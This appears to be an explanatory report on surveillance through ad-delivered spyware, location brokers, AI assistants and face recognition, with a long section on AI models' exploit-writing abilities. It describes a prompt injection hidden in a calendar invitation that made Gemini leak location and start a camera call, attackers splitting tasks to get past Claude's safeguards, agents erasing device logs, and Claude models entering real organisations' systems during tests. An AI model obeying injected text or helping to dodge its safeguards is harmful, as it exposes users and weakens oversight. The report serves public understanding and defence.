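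The method relied on the automatic auctions that fill advertising space on websites and in apps. Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels* explains that the device supplies information for each auction, including its IP address, its location and an advertising ID, a number that identifies the phone to advertisers. When Discover-Tech won, its ad ran a small program that contacted the company's server. The server returned nothing more to almost everyone, but if a customer had selected that device, it returned code that began the infection. The ad could load without appearing on the screen.

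News reports disagree about how many infections the researchers proved. ABC Color's *Denuncian espionaje a periodistas con anuncios de internet distribuidos también en España* (2026) reports that at least 45 Al Jazeera devices were attacked and infected, while EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) says that 45 is the number targeted, not the number of confirmed infections. The file that the Citizen Lab identified as Candiru's spyware came from a Windows computer, so the case is stronger evidence about delivery by advertisement than about phones. Digi24's *O companie israeliană specializată în tehnologia publicitară a contribuit la instalarea* puts the tool's estimated cost at several million dollars. The ads reached well beyond the listed targets, appearing on nearly 200,000 websites and apps. The security firm Confiant, where Roshan and Stein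 work, estimated that Discover-Tech delivered about ten million ads a day.

### From chosen people to crowds

Coruna was first used against chosen victims, but thieves later used it far more widely. In February 2025 the Google group captured parts of it when a surveillance company's customer used it in an attack. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users from one area. By the end of the year criminals in China were running it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones regardless of their location.

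Coruna contains 23 exploits for iPhones running software released from 2019 to 2023. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) concludes that the United States built it and that someone then leaked or stole it. Smalley's *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (2026) links it to Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris Trenchant, who went to prison for selling stolen exploits. Google's researchers say only that it is unclear how Coruna changed hands and that its spread suggests a market in second-hand exploits.

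DarkSword spread even faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traced its use to several groups from November 2025 onwards, with victims in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Within a week of the public disclosure in March 2026, anyone could copy a version from the internet. The criminals who picked it up did not share the spyware makers' reason for keeping victims few. They had not paid for the exploits, and the flaws were already public, so they had reason to attack as many unpatched phones as possible before the owners updated.

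They did so mostly through advertising and hacked or neglected websites. Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026) describes an infection that began when an ad loaded while the user was scrolling. An operation called DeadTag bought more than 660 lapsed web domains. Thousands of sites, with a combined 135 million visits a month, still loaded code from those domains, and DeadTag sold the resulting traffic to other criminals. Roshan and Stein found a separate group, MoldyRoost, that bought its own ads, used more than 480 advertising domains and targeted over 47 countries. In November, intruders altered an advertising system used by Dutch publishers, and at least 12 websites, including a football news site and a science site, attacked visitors' older iPhones, according to Cybernews' *Hackers turned at least 12 Dutch websites into traps for older iPhones*.

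These figures count people who may have encountered an attack, not phones that the criminals infected. Most visitors presumably had an Android phone, a computer or an updated iPhone. Telegram's chief executive has said that hackers are attacking iPhones "on a massive scale", but gave no number. Smalley gives a more direct figure, reporting that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from over 42,000 devices.

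iVerify has measured infections among people who check their phones with its software. It found 1.07 per 1,000 consumer scans in 2026, and attributed about three quarters of all its detections to criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. The rate was actually higher two years earlier, when the company found Pegasus alone on 2.5 of every 1,000 phones. This doesn't mean that spyware became rarer. In 2024 many of the people who had their phones checked already had reason to suspect spyware, and since then the number of ordinary users has quadrupled. These people still chose to run a scan, so the rate cannot stand for all iPhones, and iVerify benefits from public concern about spyware.

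Even so, the attacks have clearly shifted from selected people towards large numbers of people. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that even Apple's warnings about commercial spyware reached the children of a bus driver in Ottawa and a limousine driver in Australia. iVerify saw no reason for anyone to spy on them, though there may have been one it didn't know about, such as a relative or a passenger. A handful of cases is weak evidence of a trend in government spying, but the evidence for a trend in crime is much better.

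The criminals mostly wanted money. The software that Coruna installed on phones looked for QR codes in saved pictures and searched notes for phrases such as "bank account", to find the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. (Some of the comments in its code read as if a language model had written them.) Very simple software can search for a wallet key, whereas the Korean camera hackers had to find saleable scenes in their footage. Someone who wanted to know which of 42,000 phone owners was having an affair or planning a protest would need software that can interpret what people write, which language models can now do.

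DarkSword's users installed several kinds of spyware, including one that could record through the microphone. Another copied the phone's messages, location history, health records and hidden photos all at once, then stopped running. For an AI trying to learn about a person, such a copy would often be more useful than weeks of live video from the same phone, and much quicker to collect.

### Location data that anyone can buy

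The ad auctions that helped Discover-Tech find its targets also supply the trade in location data. Many companies receive the description of the phone so they can decide whether to bid, and those that lose the auction can keep the information. Data brokers also pay app makers to include tracking code that reports the phone's position directly. The brokers sort the locations by advertising ID and sell a record of where each phone has been.

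The record has no name on it, but a name is usually easy to add. Very few people share both a home address and a workplace, so knowing where a phone is at night and during working hours narrows down whose it is. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with each position known only to the nearest phone tower and the nearest hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95 percent of the people. Cybernews' *Al Jazeera journalists targeted by spyware through online ads* describes a more direct method, in which a group used Discover-Tech's systems to exploit phone companies and link advertising IDs to phone numbers.

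Webloc, a search tool sold by the American company Penlink, shows how large these collections have become. The Hacker News reported in April 2026 that, according to the Citizen Lab, Webloc used advertising data to track 500 million devices, and its users included Hungarian domestic intelligence, El Salvador's national police and several American police departments. That is far more phones than any known spyware has infected. But the data is patchy, because a phone appears in it only when an app sends something, and some positions are rough guesses from an IP address. This makes it better for finding out where someone lives than for following them down a street.

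App makers do not always know they are part of this trade. In January 2025 hackers stole data from the broker Gravy Analytics, and the leaked files listed thousands of apps, including popular games and dating apps. Some of the apps' makers said they had never dealt with the company. The data most likely came from ad auctions inside the apps. Users can reduce how much data brokers get by refusing apps permission to track them, deleting the advertising ID on Android, and giving location access only to apps that need it.

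In June 2025, Aniketh Girish, Gunes Acar and colleagues revealed that Meta and Yandex had found a way for websites and apps to share data despite the sandbox. Millions of websites contain tracking code from one of the two companies. When someone opened such a site in an Android browser, the code passed an identifier to that company's app on the same phone, through a channel meant for communication between programs on one device. Since people are usually logged in to Facebook or Instagram, Meta could link their browsing to a named account. Deleting cookies or browsing in private mode did not prevent this.

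Two of the largest internet companies used the method on ordinary phones before outsiders described it in public. Yandex had used its version for eight years, since 2017, and Meta had used its version since September 2024. Meta stopped on the day the researchers published their findings. A sandbox stops one program from taking another's data, but here the same company had written both programs to share data with each other. The method collected browsing data, not sound or pictures.

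### Whether phones listen for advertisers

*Panoptispy*, a 2018 study of 17,260 Android apps, found no app that secretly recorded conversations and sent them away. It is the largest test of the common belief that phones listen to conversations to choose advertisements. Elleen Pan and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the apps' code for functions that use the camera and microphone. They then ran more than 9,000 of the apps on real phones while software tapped through the screens, and searched the outgoing traffic for sound, pictures and video.

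Researchers unexpectedly found that some apps contained code from outside companies that recorded the screen while the app was open and uploaded the pictures or video. The code needed no permission because it recorded only the app it was part of. In one food delivery app, the recording included a page where customers typed their postcode.

The study had limits that matter more now than they did then. Automatic tapping does not hold conversations, so an app that waited for speech might have stayed quiet. The researchers also acknowledged that an app could turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text, which their search for audio would have missed. Phones in 2018 did this poorly, and today's phones do it well. On the other hand, an app that listened all day would now have to show the microphone dot all day and would drain the battery. (Using the motion sensors instead would avoid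 the dot, but they pick up speech much less clearly.)

Microphones sometimes record when nobody meant them to. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Daniel Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television to smart speakers and found no sign of constant recording. But the speakers mistook ordinary dialogue for their wake words, sometimes many times a day, and some of the recordings were long enough to catch part of a conversation. In 2023 the American media company Cox Media Group advertised a service called "Active Listening" that supposedly targeted ads based on what people said near their devices. Reporters found the sales material, but nobody has published measurements showing that the service works.

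Secretly listening to people to target advertisements is therefore unlikely to be common, though the evidence cannot rule it out for every app. It would also be an inefficient way to choose which advertisements to show. An advertiser who knows that two phones spent the evening in the same house, and that the owner of one searched for tents, can show tent advertisements to the owner of the other without listening to either person.

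### AI assistants as a way in

Phones now include AI assistants that are meant to read across apps. With the user's permission, Google's Gemini can search email and calendars, send messages, and answer questions about what is on the screen or in front of the camera. In December 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance and ZTE released a phone whose assistant could see the screen and press buttons in other apps. WeChat and some payment apps soon restricted it. A banking app would detect much the same behavior from such an assistant as from spyware, whether or not the user had agreed to it.

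An outsider can misuse this access without any exploit chain. Language models do not reliably distinguish their users' instructions from instructions in the text they read, so a stranger can hide commands in an email or a web page, an attack called prompt injection. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair (2025) put such commands in a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Gemini about the day's appointments, it read the invitation and followed the commands.

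On Android phones, the researchers got Gemini to open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location and to start a Zoom call that streamed video from the phone's camera. They also extracted details of emails. They told Google about the attacks, and Google added defences before they published. These included checks for suspicious instructions and more requests for confirmation. The researchers attacked their own accounts, and neither they nor Google reported any use of the method on a real victim.

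The experiment still matters for secret collection because it used only permissions the user had granted, which let Gemini read the calendar and Zoom use the camera. Anyone looking at the phone could have seen the call start, but reading email in the background would be much harder to notice. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection, like ordinary fraud, may never go away completely. The damage from a successful attack depends on how much the assistant can access and whether it asks the user before acting.

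If the assistant sends the contents of the screen to its maker's servers, the maker can access the data without breaking into the phone, just as a cloud camera company can access footage without breaking into the camera. Nobody examining the phone could tell if the company changed what it does with the data. Processing the data on the phone avoids this, but the most capable models are still too large to run there.

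### The phones nobody examines

iVerify has scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer phones. Even if the number were a million, that would be about one phone for every 4,600 people who go online with their own smartphone. Laboratories such as Amnesty's and the Citizen Lab examine far fewer, and mostly phones whose owners are journalists, activists or politicians, or have had a warning from Apple or WhatsApp. An ordinary person with no reason to worry almost never gets a proper examination.

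Apple sends warnings to people in many countries when it thinks someone has singled them out. That rule makes sense for government spyware but works poorly for attacks on large numbers of people. iVerify knew of no warning that went to a phone on which it had found Coruna or DarkSword.

An examination may also come too late to find evidence of an attack. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, writes that spyware on phones generally does not survive a restart and leaves few traces. Some of the spyware installed with DarkSword deletes the phone's crash reports, which investigators use to find failed or clumsy attacks. Restarting the phone or updating its software best protects the owner, but it can remove the evidence along with the spyware, and that evidence may be the only proof of an attack.

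Infections are particularly hard to detect on Android phones. Amnesty examined 15 of them in its 2021 study and confirmed no infections, but Android kept fewer of the records that had revealed Pegasus on iPhones. The large number of published iPhone cases is therefore partly due to infections being easier to detect on iPhones. Even a perfect examination of a phone could not show who had bought its owner's location from a broker, because the sale happened on other people's computers.

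## How well AI systems break into devices, in tests and in real attacks

In most known takeovers of cameras and phones, people found the flaws and wrote the exploits themselves. AI models can now do both. The best models have broken into fully updated browsers and servers, which are usually much better defended than a camera. A criminal has also used AI agents to break into company websites for about $50 each. Researchers have published much less about small connected devices, and the most detailed test used a simulated device that its designers had made easy to attack.

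### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Until the spring of 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at writing exploits for them. That changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

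The 181 are successful attempts, not separate flaws, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed the flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, so a real intruder would have needed another exploit to reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic acknowledged the missing sandbox when it reported the older model's two exploits.

A test on FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, came closer to a real attack. Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws and write exploits, and gave it no help after that. Within hours, it found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing software and wrote an exploit that would give anyone on the internet full control of a server running that software, without a password. That part of FreeBSD lacked several common protections, which made the job easier. The firmware in cheap cameras often lacks the same protections.

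Camera makers usually keep their source code secret, but this is less of an obstacle than it was. Mythos Preview could reconstruct approximate source code from a compiled program and then search it for flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that this method gave them full control of some smartphones through firmware flaws. They do not say whether the attacks would work from a distance, and they withheld the details because nobody had fixed the flaws yet.

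Some camera takeovers depend on a different kind of mistake, called a logic bug, in which the program runs as written but lacks a rule it should have, such as the missing check in the DJI Romo case. Ordinary testing tools tend to miss logic bugs because nothing crashes. Mythos Preview found several in web applications, including some that let people log in without a password or second login step and some that let a stranger become an administrator. At a cloud camera company, a flaw like that could do as much harm as the Verkada breach. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs. The simplest worked best, so an attacker may not need an elaborate system.

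*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on larger sets of known flaws. University researchers assembled one set of 898 flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them, each within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The researchers had switched off some of the software's defences, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on an up-to-date phone, but a somewhat better guide to attacks on devices that never had those defences.

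### The October exploit chains

In April, Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger, but even after several thousand scans it could not get past the kernel's defences to break in remotely. By October, a newer model could break in this way. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains built with an unreleased research model, one of which takes full control of a Linux server without a login or any action by a user. This took 53 minutes in the test, according to IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel*.

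Many IP cameras run Linux, but this exploit would probably not work on most of them. It requires a device that accepts multipath TCP, a way of spreading one connection over several networks, which cameras have little need for. The result is more important as a sign of progress, because in October the model overcame the kind of defences that had stopped its predecessor in April.

The other four chains attacked Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each one needs. The Chrome chain ran a program on a Mac within seconds of a web page loading. The Safari chain let a malicious website read data from other sites where the user was logged in. If the user checked a home camera in the same browser, the website might have been able to read data from the camera account without anyone attacking the camera itself. The Windows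 chain only crashed servers.

The Android chain copied photos and other data from a locked phone, but the attacker had to connect to the phone by cable. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the model found the chain by analysing code and testing on a Pixel 9. The attack would suit a thief or a border guard, who already has the phone, better than someone who wants to watch its owner for weeks.

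Unlike Pegasus and DarkSword, none of the five chains takes over a phone from a distance. Anthropic's published results therefore do not yet show that AI can cheaply replace the most expensive commercial spyware. Anthropic says the makers have fixed all the flaws, though The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix.

### When a fix shows attackers where the flaw is

Cameras are vulnerable mostly through known flaws that have not been patched, and AI has also made these easier to exploit. When a maker issues a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. This used to take specialists a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

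Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox. It wrote working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. For Windows, it had only the finished programs, not the source code, but it still turned eight of 21 fixes into exploits that gave full control of the computer. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated one of those eight flaws as unlikely to be exploited.

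Both tests covered only one step of a break-in. The Firefox exploits again targeted only the browser's code engine, and the Windows exploits required the attacker to already have a limited account on the computer. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, managed two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards switched off.

Xiao and colleagues did not test cameras, but they warn that connected devices will become more exposed where owners depend on the maker for updates. For many cameras, though, AI's speed makes little difference. Speed matters more for a browser that updates within three weeks, which may be safe from an attacker who needs a month but not from one who needs a day. A camera with an unpatched flaw from 2017 has been open to both attackers for years, and attackers did not need AI to exploit the flaw.

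AI probably makes a bigger difference for obscure camera brands. Few experts would spend a month trying to break into a camera that hardly anyone owns, but an attacker might spend $2,000 on having an AI try, especially since many brands share the same software. Attacking a camera could cost more or less than attacking Windows, which is harder to break into but much better documented.

### Tests on small connected devices

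Some makers never issue fixes, so an attacker has no new version to compare with the old one and must find flaws in the firmware directly. FIRMHIVE, a research system from 2025, used AI agents to do this. It identified 1,802 flaws with a precision of 71 percent, so roughly three in ten of its alerts were wrong. An attacker could rule out the false alerts by buying one of the devices and testing them on it, but would still have to exploit the real flaws on a device in someone's home.

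The experiment in *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, July 2026) did include the break-in. It used two agents built on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1. One scanned the target, looked up published flaws in its software and planned the attacks. The other carried out the attacks and tried a different approach when one failed. The target was IoTGoat, a practice system that imitates a home router and deliberately contains common weaknesses.

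The agents tried ten attacks 20 times each and succeeded in 189 of the 200 attempts. Eight of the ten attacks took less than a minute on average, and the slowest took a little over two. Every attempt to copy personal data about invented users, including their locations, succeeded, as did every attempt to erase the device's logs, which might have revealed a break-in. Only five of the 11 failures happened because the model refused to help. Most of the others were mistakes in long commands.

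Like a neglected camera, IoTGoat runs a small version of Linux and has the kind of default password and outdated software that Russian intelligence exploited in Dutch cameras. But it is a virtual machine with no lens or video stream, and its weaknesses are public teaching material. In one output that Swinea and colleagues reproduce, the model names an IoTGoat exercise and chooses the exploit that fits the intended solution. The exercise was probably in the model's training data, so the success rate partly reflects memorization.

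The agents also started on the same network as the target. Few cameras can be reached directly from the internet, so an agent would usually have to get into a home or office network first, or go through the manufacturer's servers. These agents would probably break into a camera that still had its factory password within minutes. Mirai, which contained no AI, would also have broken into such a camera in 2016. The experiment provides little evidence of how the agents would do against cameras with a strong password and current firmware.

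*ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, November 2026) describes an AI system whose intended targets include smart cameras. A planning agent directs several specialised agents and changes the plan when one route into the network fails. However, the design assumes that the client supplies a list of every device with its make, model and software version. A company that hires security testers can provide such a list, but a secret intruder would have to compile it. The paper's stated contributions are the design and a survey of earlier work, so it is not evidence of how often the system would succeed.

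A few results involve real devices. Pironti and colleagues mention an earlier project, PETIoT, in which human testers followed a set procedure and found previously unknown flaws in the Tapo C200, a home camera made by TP-Link. In April 2026 the security company Calif reported on its blog that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had hacked a Samsung television. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026) lists the case among other AI-assisted attacks on real products. A television, like a camera, runs its maker's own firmware. One successful hack is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that AI can help break into a real household device as well as a practice system.

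### Attacks on real organisations

Criminals and governments have already used AI agents against real targets. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the operation as routine security testing and splitting it into small steps that looked harmless. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up passwords.

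A year later, one person using AI agents achieved far more with less effort. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story from October 2026, relies on Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, who found the hacker's control software exposed on the internet and watched it work. From 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and got into more than 100. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

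When the agents found no weakness in a large company's main website, they searched public records for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had made its server run their commands. The same method would be relevant to cameras, because camera platforms also have control panels.

Fagerland estimated the cost of the AI at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that this cost is unconfirmed and that it is hard to tell which models the hacker used. The damage is less certain than the number of companies. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and SharkNinja, one of the victims, said that the affected site held only product support information.

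The South Korean hackers earned so little from each camera that spending fifty dollars to break into a single one would usually not be worthwhile. But once an AI agent has written an exploit for one model, an ordinary program can repeat the attack on other cameras of that model for almost nothing. AI is therefore more likely to help criminals break into a new model than to help them repeat an attack they already have.

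Symantec, another security company, found a more direct link to cameras when it captured an AI agent that attackers had been using, along with a related script written for camera servers. The script is evidence that someone involved was interested in camera systems, but on its own it does not show that an agent secretly watched anybody.

People chose the targets in these attacks, but not in the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where Claude models got into three organisations' real systems during tests.

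### How much expert help AI still needs

Several people who have built exploits with AI say that the work still needs an expert. They include the researchers who used Mythos to get past Apple's new memory protection, which was among the most impressive results of the year. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes a week-long attempt to attack the copy of Chrome built into the chat program Discord. Claude Opus succeeded, but it needed about 20 hours of human help with dead ends and $2,283 in fees, and that copy of Chrome was nine major versions out of date. Imperva's *Hacking Safari with GPT 5.4* reports that the OpenAI model found flaws in Safari and helped to combine them, but needed someone who knew which ones were worth pursuing.

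Anthropic's reports are also hard to check on this point. The company says the October chains needed "little human involvement", but The Hacker News notes that it does not break down what people did at each stage. Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* describes several months of work by Anthropic's security researchers, on a platform that ran many agents in parallel. Few criminals could match that effort, although a government could.

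In other cases, however, the models had little or no guidance, as with the FreeBSD exploit. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The hacker Fagerland watched gave the agents very little direction. Twenty hours of an expert's time is also much less than the weeks a difficult exploit used to take.

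The disagreement partly reflects differences between targets. Experts still seem to matter a great deal in attacks on current phones and browsers, where an exploit has to get through several layers of defence. They matter less for a poorly maintained website, and probably even less for an old camera. Cameras resemble Discord, with its outdated copy of Chrome, because they also contain third-party software that the maker may not have updated for years.

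Access to the best models matters too. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to 12 months. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) argues that restricting the top models achieves less than it seems, because ordinary commercial models can repeat some of their discoveries with a well-designed workflow. But finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and in Anthropic's tests, models differed much more in their ability to exploit flaws than to find them.

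### Whether defenders can keep up

The same models help defenders. Anthropic reported 62 serious flaws in Chrome to Google, which had fixed them all by Chrome 156. InfoQ (2026) reports that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. Accuracy matters because maintainers have little time to investigate false alarms. Human experts who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

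Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with earlier automated testing tools, but say attackers could have the advantage in the short term. By April, when they wrote, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found, partly because the flaws were new and human experts had to check the most serious ones first. Six months later, experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered fixing flaws a greater obstacle than finding them.

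Google can repair a flaw in Chrome and send the new version to most users automatically. Fixing a Linux flaw in a camera takes more steps. The Linux developers fix the kernel, the camera maker builds new firmware with the fixed version, and the owner often has to install it. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that even the ordinary versions of Linux used on computers did not all get the October fix at the same time. A camera maker that has stopped supporting a product won't release the fix for it at all.

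Anthropic's disclosure rules are better suited to browsers than to cameras. The company gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then waits 45 days after the fix before publishing technical details. Most browsers will have the fix by then, but the owner of a nursery camera may never hear that there is one.

AI-assisted defence can therefore make abandoned devices less safe. Attackers can study each fix for clues to a flaw that unsupported cameras still have, and AI speeds this up. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because it depends on how quickly cameras in homes and shops receive fixes. Xiao and colleagues measured patching times only for ordinary computer software.

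AI could help secure cameras that work through the maker's servers by checking each new piece of server code for errors like DJI's before customers depend on it.

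## How much AI can learn from footage and sensor data

AI can match two good photographs of the same face almost without error, and can search a collection of millions for a match. It does much worse with pictures of passers-by taken by street cameras. The same software recognised 89 percent of the people it was looking for in one British test and only about half in another. Language models have become good at working out who somebody is from scattered details. More exotic methods, such as recovering speech from a phone's motion sensor or recognising people by their effect on Wi-Fi signals, have worked in experiments but have no documented use on unsuspecting people.

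### How software recognises a face

Face recognition software first finds the faces in a picture and adjusts each one to a standard size and position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. The network has learned from a very large set of photographs to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person, even if the light or angle changes, and different lists for different people. To identify a stranger, the software compares the new list with stored lists for known people, a set the police call a watch list. Each comparison gives a similarity score. If the best score is above a threshold the operator has set, the software reports a match.

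Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more of the people it is looking for. Each error rate therefore means little without the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises its results up to 30 March 2026. The system that was best at comparing police mugshots missed about one true match in 500, at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. The same system missed about one in 30 when matching kiosk pictures to visa photos. Kiosk pictures are still fairly good, because the person stands close to the camera.

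These figures keep improving. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It reported over 40 percent fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry made, but the announcement includes no error rates.

NIST's main tests do not measure how well software recognises people in surveillance video. Researchers have large collections of passport photos reliably matched to names, but no comparable collection of blurred, half-hidden faces in crowds. The best substitute is to record volunteers as they pass real cameras.

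### Two tests in the street

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that the police in Essex, England, use to scan crowds. The laboratory, which is Britain's national measurement institute, used video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff among more than 100,000 members of the public. Each volunteer made about ten passes. At the threshold the police use, the software recognised the volunteers on 89 percent of their passes. With a watch list of 18,000 photographs, it would wrongly flag about one in 5,700 passes by people who were not on the list.

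The conditions were fairly easy for the software. The days were bright, the watch-list photographs were taken the same day as the video, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. Even so, the success rate ranged from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

University of Cambridge researchers got a much lower figure when they sent 188 actors past working police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the software correctly identified 50.7 percent of people on the watch list at the same threshold. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that both studies found that the surroundings affected performance, but it does not explain the gap. Light, camera position and the way people walked could all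 have contributed. Half is probably the safer estimate for a camera that nobody has set up for face recognition, and a camera high on a shop wall could do worse.

One missed sighting matters less to someone who can use many cameras. If each camera independently had a 50 percent chance of recognising a person, all four cameras in a group of four would miss them only about 6 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a hat and sunglasses make a person hard to recognise on every camera.

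### A million people and ten suspects

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for a few people in a large crowd. Suppose a million people pass a set of cameras in a day and ten of them are on a watch list. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right.

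One in a thousand is the highest rate that British police guidance suggests for most operations. Current systems can do much better. Government Technology's *LFR leading to arrests in London* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent for London's Metropolitan Police, from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. That is about one in 300,000. If the system still caught nine of the ten suspects, the result would change like this:

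| Rate of false alarms | Basis for the rate | False alarms per million people | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit in police guidance | 1,000 | Under 1% |
| 1 in 5,700 | Laboratory's estimate, 18,000 photos on the list | 175 | About 5% |
| 1 in 57,000 | Laboratory's estimate, 1,800 photos on the list | 18 | About a third |
| 1 in 300,000 | London police operations | 3 | About three quarters |

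The London figure doesn't measure how many wanted people walked past undetected. It also doesn't guarantee that most alerts elsewhere will be correct, because that depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. For example, British Transport Police scanned over 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

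A longer list produces more false alarms because each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble somebody on it. The laboratory's calculation assumes that false alarms rise in proportion to the number of photographs. If that held for a list of 18 million, the software would wrongly name roughly one in six passers-by who were not on it. Finding a few chosen people is therefore much easier than naming everyone in the street.

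Phone location can remove many false alarms. Suppose the watcher has also bought location data covering the people on the watch list. Whenever the software flags someone, the watcher checks whether the named person's phone was near the camera at that moment. Some correct alarms will fail this check because the person left their phone at home or their apps sent nothing, so suppose six of the nine pass. If one in a hundred of the people named in false alarms happened to be nearby, the 1,000 false alarms would fall to ten. Six of the remaining 16 alarms would then be right, compared with 9 of 1,009 before.

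These two proportions are invented, and the result depends heavily on how precise the location data is. If it shows only which city a phone is in, perhaps a fifth of the false alarms, or 200, would pass. The watcher could also start by listing the phones near the camera, then compare the face only with photographs of their owners. A list of a few hundred people would produce very few false alarms, though the watcher would first need their names and photographs.

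Phone data is more useful for checking a face recognition match than a second camera running the same software, because a person who looks like someone on the watchlist will still look like them to the second camera. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, three of the 401 volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts at the threshold police use. Phone data goes wrong for different reasons, so it can correct mistakes that another camera would repeat.

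### Who the mistakes fall on

Face recognition produces more false matches for women than for men, and more for Black and Asian people than for white people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in NIST's tests of ten leading systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as frequent for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as frequent for women as for men. NIST uses country of origin as a rough stand-in for race, and its figures may exaggerate the racial gap if some countries' records contain more mislabelled photographs. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that in practice the difference between racial groups is about a factor of 1.5.

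If a tenth of the million passers-by are Black and their risk of a false match is 23 times as high, they will account for about 720 of the 1,000 false alarms. With the lower estimate of 1.5 times, they will account for about 140.

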